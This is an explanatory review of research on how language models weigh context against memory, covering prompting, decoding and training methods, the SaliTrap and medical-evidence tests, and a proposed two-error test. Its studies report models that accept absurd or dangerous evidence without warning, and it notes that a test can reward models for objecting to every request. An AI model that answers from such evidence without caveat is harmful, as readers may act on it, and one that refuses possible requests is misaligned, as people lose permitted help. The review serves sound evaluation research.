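People who use or build on a trained model can change how much it relies on its context. They can reword the prompt, change how the program turns scores into words, train the model further, or set a direction in its activations, as Minder and colleagues did. Researchers have tested these methods mostly on altered facts and seldom on stories like John's. A method that makes a model follow its context more closely can also make it follow a context that is false, irrelevant or incomplete.

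### Asking for the narrator's opinion

*Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents the context as somebody's statement. The prompt puts the passage in quotation marks after "Bob said" and asks, for example, who runs Twitter "in Bob's opinion". Even a model that can recall who runs Twitter needs the passage to find out Bob's opinion.

They tested text-davinci-003 on passages in which a program had replaced the true answer, using only questions the model could answer correctly from memory. They also put up to 16 worked examples before the question. The example passages were genuine in some runs and contained a replaced answer in others. The table gives the memorization ratio in percent, and a lower figure means the model followed the passage more.

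| Prompt | No examples | Genuine examples | Altered examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage and question only | 35.2 | 53.3 | 7.0 |
| "Based on the given text" added | 16.6 | 41.0 | 4.9 |
| Instruction to read the passage | 17.7 | 40.8 | 6.8 |
| Bob's opinion | 11.0 | 32.1 | 3.9 |
| Bob's opinion and instruction | 9.1 | 29.3 | 3.0 |

The altered examples accounted for most of the reduction, since they lowered the ratio to 7% even with the plainest prompt. Genuine examples raised the ratio. In a genuine example, the passage and the model's memory give the same answer, so the example doesn't show which one to use.

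Adding a narrator works partly because it changes the question. If Bob is wrong, "Who runs Twitter in Bob's opinion?" and "Who runs Twitter?" have different right answers. Du and colleagues still asked about the fact itself, and found that models were less likely to adopt a claim when it was attributed to somebody else. Both results make sense if models' answers depend partly on whose view the question is about. The soup question is already about John's own taste, so adding Bob would probably help less there. The 2023 paper also leaves out tasks that, like the soup question, require several steps of reasoning from the new information.

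The prompts did little harm when the passage was genuine. The model's output contained the right answer in 92.1% of cases with the plain prompt and 90.5% with the narrator and the instruction. The prompts also raised the share of "I don't know" answers from 30.6% to 87.8% on questions that the documents did not answer. The paper counts this as an improvement, which it is for a program that extracts information from documents. But most people would be puzzled by the result in the paper's own example, where the passage is about where Bill Gates was born, the question is whether he founded Microsoft, and the official answer is "I don't know".

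Later work shows that instructions can make models rely either more or less on a passage. Lai and Huang found that telling models to prefer the passage made them adopt more false answers. They also tested a prompt that warned that the passage might be deliberately misleading and told the model to trust its own knowledge in a conflict. On older events, this warning lowered the adoption of false answers in all five models and changed accuracy with true passages by less than a point. Under the prompt that asked for a check but favoured the passage, GPT-5.1 had replaced 552 correct answers with false ones. With the warning, it answered 546 of those correctly. The warning helped much less on events after the model's knowledge cutoff. On these, o4-mini still adopted 75.2% of the false answers, compared with 82.3% under the neutral prompt, presumably because it had few answers of its own.

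### Comparing scores with and without the context

*Context-aware decoding* leaves the prompt alone and changes the scores from which the program picks each word. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, run the model twice at every step, once with the context and once without, and combine the two results:

new score = (1 + a) × score with the context − a × score without it

The number a sets the strength of the adjustment, and a = 0 gives ordinary decoding. Suppose a model has read that John likes soup only cold and now has to complete "John likes his soup". With invented scores, and only two possible words, a = 1 gives:

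| | Score of "hot" | Score of "cold" | Probability of "cold" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the story | 3.0 | 0.5 | 8% |
| With the story | 2.0 | 1.5 | 38% |
| Adjusted | 2 × 2.0 − 3.0 = 1.0 | 2 × 1.5 − 0.5 = 2.5 | 82% |

The story had made "cold" more likely but not likely enough, and the adjustment completes the switch. In terms of odds:

adjusted odds = odds without the context × (strength of the context's evidence)^(1 + a)

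Without the story, the model here favours "hot" by about 12 to 1, and the story's strength is about 7.4. Dividing the odds by 7.4 once leaves "hot" ahead by 1.6 to 1. With a = 1, the method counts the story's evidence twice, so it divides by 7.4 again and puts "cold" ahead by 4.5 to 1.

The adjustment can't supply evidence the model missed in the story, because doubling a tiny shift gives another tiny shift. If the model misreads the story and shifts towards the wrong answer, the adjustment shifts it further that way.

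Shi and colleagues tested eight models from 2023 or earlier with a = 1. They report the percentage of answers that exactly match the expected one:

| | Altered passages | Altered quotations | Genuine passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 30B, ordinary decoding | 9.6 | 25.8 | 23.8 |
| LLaMA 30B, adjusted | 37.7 | 50.6 | 34.0 |
| Flan-T5-xxl, ordinary decoding | 73.0 | 82.0 | 85.5 |
| Flan-T5-xxl, adjusted | 77.1 | 88.7 | 82.5 |

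LLaMA's score on altered passages nearly quadrupled, though the model still got most of them wrong. Its score on genuine passages also rose by ten points, so some of the improvement is unrelated to conflicts. Flan-T5-xxl, which had an 18.5-point accuracy gap on the paired stories, gained four points on altered passages and lost three on genuine ones. Shi and colleagues attribute the loss to the model having been trained on those genuine questions.

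### How the adjustment harms ordinary cases

The loss can also follow from the formula. The adjustment favours words whose scores the context has raised, and an answer that was already likely has less room to rise. Suppose John likes his soup hot, as most people do, and the model is asked how he likes the tomato soup in a story. Without the story, "hot" scores 3.0 and "tomato" scores −2.0. With it, "hot" rises only to 3.5, while "tomato" rises to 2.0 because the story mentions the word. The model then answers "hot" with a probability of 82%. At a = 1, the scores become 4.0 for "hot" and 6.0 for "tomato", and the probability of "hot" drops to 12%.

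Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding*, measured such losses in four open models from 2023 and 2024. The table gives Llama 3 8B's accuracy, in percent, on three sets of ordinary questions and two sets with altered facts. The third row shows results for a method that treats words differently depending on whether they seem to involve a conflict, from *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint* (2024).

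| | Natural Questions | SQuAD | TriviaQA | NQ-Swap (altered) | Counterfacts (altered) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 67.4 | 87.2 | 88.6 | 47.2 | 48.1 |
| Context-aware decoding | 51.0 | 72.6 | 55.8 | 56.0 | 57.6 |
| Word-by-word method | 68.4 | 86.9 | 87.5 | 52.1 | 52.1 |
| Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding | 73.4 | 88.9 | 88.0 | 65.3 | 67.3 |

Context-aware decoding gained about nine points on each altered set and lost between 15 and 33 points on the ordinary ones. It did worse than standard decoding on all three ordinary sets with all four models. However, it slightly improved both Llama 2 models on another set that the researchers built, even on questions without a conflict, while Mistral 7B's accuracy on those questions fell from 75.9% to 22.9%.

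The new method tries to adjust the scores only when there is a conflict:

1. As the model answers, the program records how each attention head divides its weight between the context and the answer so far.
2. A small classifier uses these figures to predict whether the context conflicts with the model's memory.
3. If it predicts no conflict, the program uses ordinary decoding.
4. If it predicts a conflict, the program applies the adjustment, with a strength that depends on the same attention figures. At the published settings, the strength lies between half of a and all of it.

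For the fourth step, the paper describes its attention score as a measure of reliance on the context, so a high score leads to a weaker adjustment. But the printed formula gives the share of attention that goes to the answer's own words, so a high score would mean less attention to the context. The classifier could learn from the score either way, but the adjustment's strength would change in the wrong direction.

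Some of the gains are also hard to explain. On the researchers' own set, Llama 2 7B scored 78.1% on questions without a conflict under ordinary decoding, 83.2% when every question received the adjustment, and 87.3% with the full method. The paper attributes the 87.3% to sending questions without a conflict to ordinary decoding, but a perfect classifier would have sent all of them there and scored 78.1%. The full method could beat both only if the classifier's false alarms fell mostly on questions that ordinary decoding got wrong. The researchers also trained the classifier on data from the same collection as the test. With training data from a different collection, the method's accuracy fell by 1.3 to 4.3 points. It still beat the other methods in three of four such tests and was just behind context-aware decoding in the fourth (76.9% against 77.5%).

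*No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) also targets losses on contexts that change nothing. All these methods need the model's scores for every candidate word, so a user who sees only finished text can't apply them.

### Training a model to give both answers

Aharoni, Neeman and colleagues (2022), in *DisentQA*, trained Google's T5 to give two answers to each question, one from the passage and one from memory. They made up to four training examples from each question. For "What country shares borders with both Belarus and Romania?", these were:

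| Passage | Answer from the passage | Answer from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine, about Ukraine | Ukraine | Ukraine |
| Altered, with Brazil in place of Ukraine | Brazil | Ukraine |
| Empty | Unanswerable | Ukraine |
| Unrelated, about a Hindu epic | Unanswerable | Ukraine |

After this training, the 11-billion-parameter version gave the altered passage's answer 84.9% of the time, compared with 66.8% for a version trained only on genuine passages. Its accuracy on genuine passages fell from 79.3% to 78.1%. A model trained on the same four kinds of passage but giving only one answer scored 85%, so the second answer did not cause the improvement.

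The model needed both altered and unanswerable examples in training to learn when its two answers should differ. On altered passages, where they should, the model trained with both kinds of example gave the same answer twice in 18.5% of cases. The rate was 92.5% without the unanswerable examples and 99.7% without the altered ones.

Even the full model's answer from memory may depend on the passage. When asked for "the guy" on *Keeping Up with the Kardashians*, its answer from memory was Scott Disick after a genuine passage and Kanye West after an altered one. Both men appeared on the show, but an answer that came only from memory shouldn't change with the passage.

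A model could handle the soup story well by giving two answers, one saying that most people wouldn't enjoy the soup and the other that John will. A reader could then see that the model had kept the rule and the exception apart. The *DisentQA* tests, however, cover only the kind of facts people look up in a search engine.

A more recent comparison, *CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025), includes training on the same four kinds of context. It applied seven methods to 11 models, though not every method to every model. The methods included fine-tuning, better prompts, two decoding methods, and switching off attention heads. On a set of search-engine questions, fine-tuning made a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters as good at using context as an unmodified one with 32 billion. But most methods could not handle relevant, conflicting and irrelevant contexts equally well. Many also scored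 better on simple generated facts than on text from real documents, which is a reason for caution about results based only on swapped names.

Newer training methods target conflicts more directly. *Context-DPO* (2024) trains a model to prefer responses that follow an altered passage over responses that follow the real facts. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (2025) uses reinforcement learning on generated questions, some with passages that contradict common sense. Training like that in *Context-DPO* rewards the model for following the passage in every conflict, so the model gets no practice in recognising passages it should not follow.

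### The walk to the car wash

A model can also make mistakes by relying too much on the details it is given. Suppose someone wants to get their car washed at a place 50 metres from home and asks whether to walk or drive. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) shows Gemini and DeepSeek recommending the walk because the distance is so short. The question doesn't mention that the car has to be at the car wash, because people take that for granted, so a model that answered only from the text would have no reason to recommend driving.

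This differs from the failure on the question about New York and the Eiffel Tower, where a model applied an unusual premise to something the premise didn't affect. Here the text has no unusual premise, but it includes a number that could be used in a calculation, and the model does the calculation without considering an ordinary fact that makes it pointless.

The researchers built a test called SaliTrap from 1,145 requests for plans or calculations. Each request involves something impossible, along with about six numbers on average. In one, a worker has to carry 300 kg of sand in an open funnel, and the user asks how many trips that will take. In another, a student plans to start studying the day after tomorrow to raise their mark on an exam whose results are already out. A model passes if it points out the problem and doesn't produce the plan. The table gives results in percent for eight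 of the 12 models, the newest of which date from the first half of 2026.

| | Pointed out the problem and stopped | Noticed the problem but carried on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8 | 13.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5 | 21.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.7 | 22.9 |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1 | 44.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 23.9 | 42.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 23.8 | 16.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.4 | 33.2 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 8.8 | 23.8 |

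In nearly all the remaining cases, the model either never raised the problem or raised it only after working on the numbers. Models did worse on requests that contained more numbers.

These scores don't show how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use, as the paper acknowledges, because a program rewrote each request until it sounded natural and at least one strong model failed on it. Four of the tested models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1) took part in that selection, which probably lowered their scores more than the others'.

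The paper also states that GLM-5.1 complied 86.2% of the time after recognising the problem. That figure excludes every case in which the model recognised the problem and stopped. Including those cases lowers it to about 56%, which is still high.

Wu, Xue and colleagues argue that the models have the missing knowledge but fail to use it. To test this, they took cases in which four models had mentioned the problem but carried on, and asked the models about the impossible step by itself. The models gave a sound answer in 90% to 97% of cases. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the test leaves out the failures in which a model never mentioned the problem.

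In a second experiment, the researchers told two models to check first whether the tools and conditions in the request met basic physical requirements. GLM-5.1's pass rate rose from 25.9% to 57.4%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 13.4% to 42.5%. The share of responses classed as complete failures fell from 27.1% to 0.4% for GLM-5.1 and from 43% to 5% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The models could therefore spot most of the problems when told to check, though GLM-5.1 still went ahead with many of the requests.

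However, the results don't include requests that look similar but are possible, so a model that objected to every request would also score well. The same instruction might lead a model to object to a worker carrying the sand in a bucket.

### Evidence that heroin works

The car wash question leaves out something that the model should supply, but text can also contain claims that a careful reader would reject. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) started with 203 medical questions, each with reports of the clinical trials that answer it. They replaced the real treatment throughout with a nonsense word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a poison or illegal drug. Removing three failed replacements left 809 items. A model had to decide whether outcomes with the treatment were higher than, lower than or similar to those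 with the alternative, or uncertain.

Without the trial reports, the nine models often chose "uncertain" for the strange treatments. With the reports, they answered much as they had for the real treatments. It made little difference whether the treatment was a nonsense word or mustard gas. For poisons, up to 80% of the written reasoning did not flag a problem. Sometimes a model noticed the oddity but explained it away. For example, when a SIM card replaced the treatment in one trial, a model suggested that the term might mean a flat, possibly absorbable material.

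Warning the models helped only slightly. One prompt told them to question whether the claims were plausible and to lean towards "uncertain" if they were not. Even with this prompt, replacing the real treatment raised each model's rate of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points on average. Neither larger models nor one trained on medical text reacted more strongly.

The researchers then had Gemini 2.5 Flash flag implausible or dangerous evidence and gave its warnings, along with the reports, to two small models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. In another attempt, the two models first answered from memory and then received that answer beside the evidence, much like the two answers in *DisentQA*. With both methods, the models commented on the oddities more often and answered "uncertain" slightly more often, but still tended to accept the evidence. Larger models might use such warnings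 better.

Whether the chosen answer was wrong is less clear. Many of the questions begin with "given these studies", and if the reports state that patients on heroin did better, "higher" describes them correctly. The ordinary prompts also defined "uncertain" in terms of weak or missing data, so no option expressed the view that the reports were absurd. Mo and colleagues don't claim that models should always reject such evidence. Their stronger complaint is that the models gave confident answers without any warning, even when they could write freely; a doctor summarising the same reports would surely add one.

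### Scoring both errors

Tests that contain only altered passages reward a model for following any text, and SaliTrap rewards it for objecting to any request. A better test would use the same text for two questions, one that the text should settle and one that ordinary knowledge should settle. Invented examples might look like this:

| Text | The text should settle | Ordinary knowledge should settle |
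|---|---|---|
| John likes soup only cold, and the pot has stood for an hour | Will John like it? | Will his guests like it? |
| According to a leaflet, soup is safe after three days on a warm counter | Is the soup safe according to the leaflet? | Should John serve it? |
| The car wash is 50 metres away | How far is it? | Should John walk or drive there to get his car washed? |

The leaflet questions would also resolve the doubt about the medical study, because a model could report the claim correctly and still advise against acting on it. Requests like those in SaliTrap also need a matching version that is possible to carry out, such as the one with the bucket instead of the funnel.

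The test should then report two error rates:

- **Ignoring the text:** the share of questions in the middle column that the model answers from ordinary knowledge.
- **Obeying the text:** the share of questions in the last column that the model answers from the text alone.

Averaging the two can hide a change in the model's behaviour. Suppose a model correctly answers 60 of 100 questions in the middle column and 90 of 100 in the last, and a new decoding method changes these figures to 85 and 65. The average is still 75%, but the model now follows the text more often. That would probably be an improvement for summarising fiction, but not for answering medical questions.

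The average also depends on how many questions of each kind the test contains. When Zhou, Li and colleagues raised the share of conflicts in their own set, accuracy fell by about 10 points with their method and about 15 with two others. A method's rank could therefore change with the mix of questions.

Researchers can measure both error rates at several settings of a method whose strength is adjustable. In context-aware decoding, raising the strength a should make the model wrongly ignore the text less often and wrongly follow it more often. A new method has improved the model's judgement only if it makes one of these errors less often than context-aware decoding does when both methods make the other error equally often. Counting the share of pairs with both answers right, as in the consistency measure for the soup stories, would also test judgement, since a model that always follows the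 text or always ignores it gets no pair right.

Lai and Huang have come closest to such a test. They pair each question with a true passage and a false one, so they could find questions on which a model made both errors. Under the neutral prompt, GPT-5.1 correctly answered 958 questions about older events whether the passage was true or false. When the prompt asked it to check the passage but rely mainly on it, the model accepted the false passage and declined to answer from the true one on 186 of those questions. The prompt that warned of misleading passages corrected both errors on 184 of the 186.

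That prompt might do badly on the story about John. It describes a context that contradicts the model's knowledge as "likely wrong", so a model could treat John's liking for cold soup as a mistake in the story. The questions about news events don't test for this, because none of them involves a person who is an exception to a common assumption.
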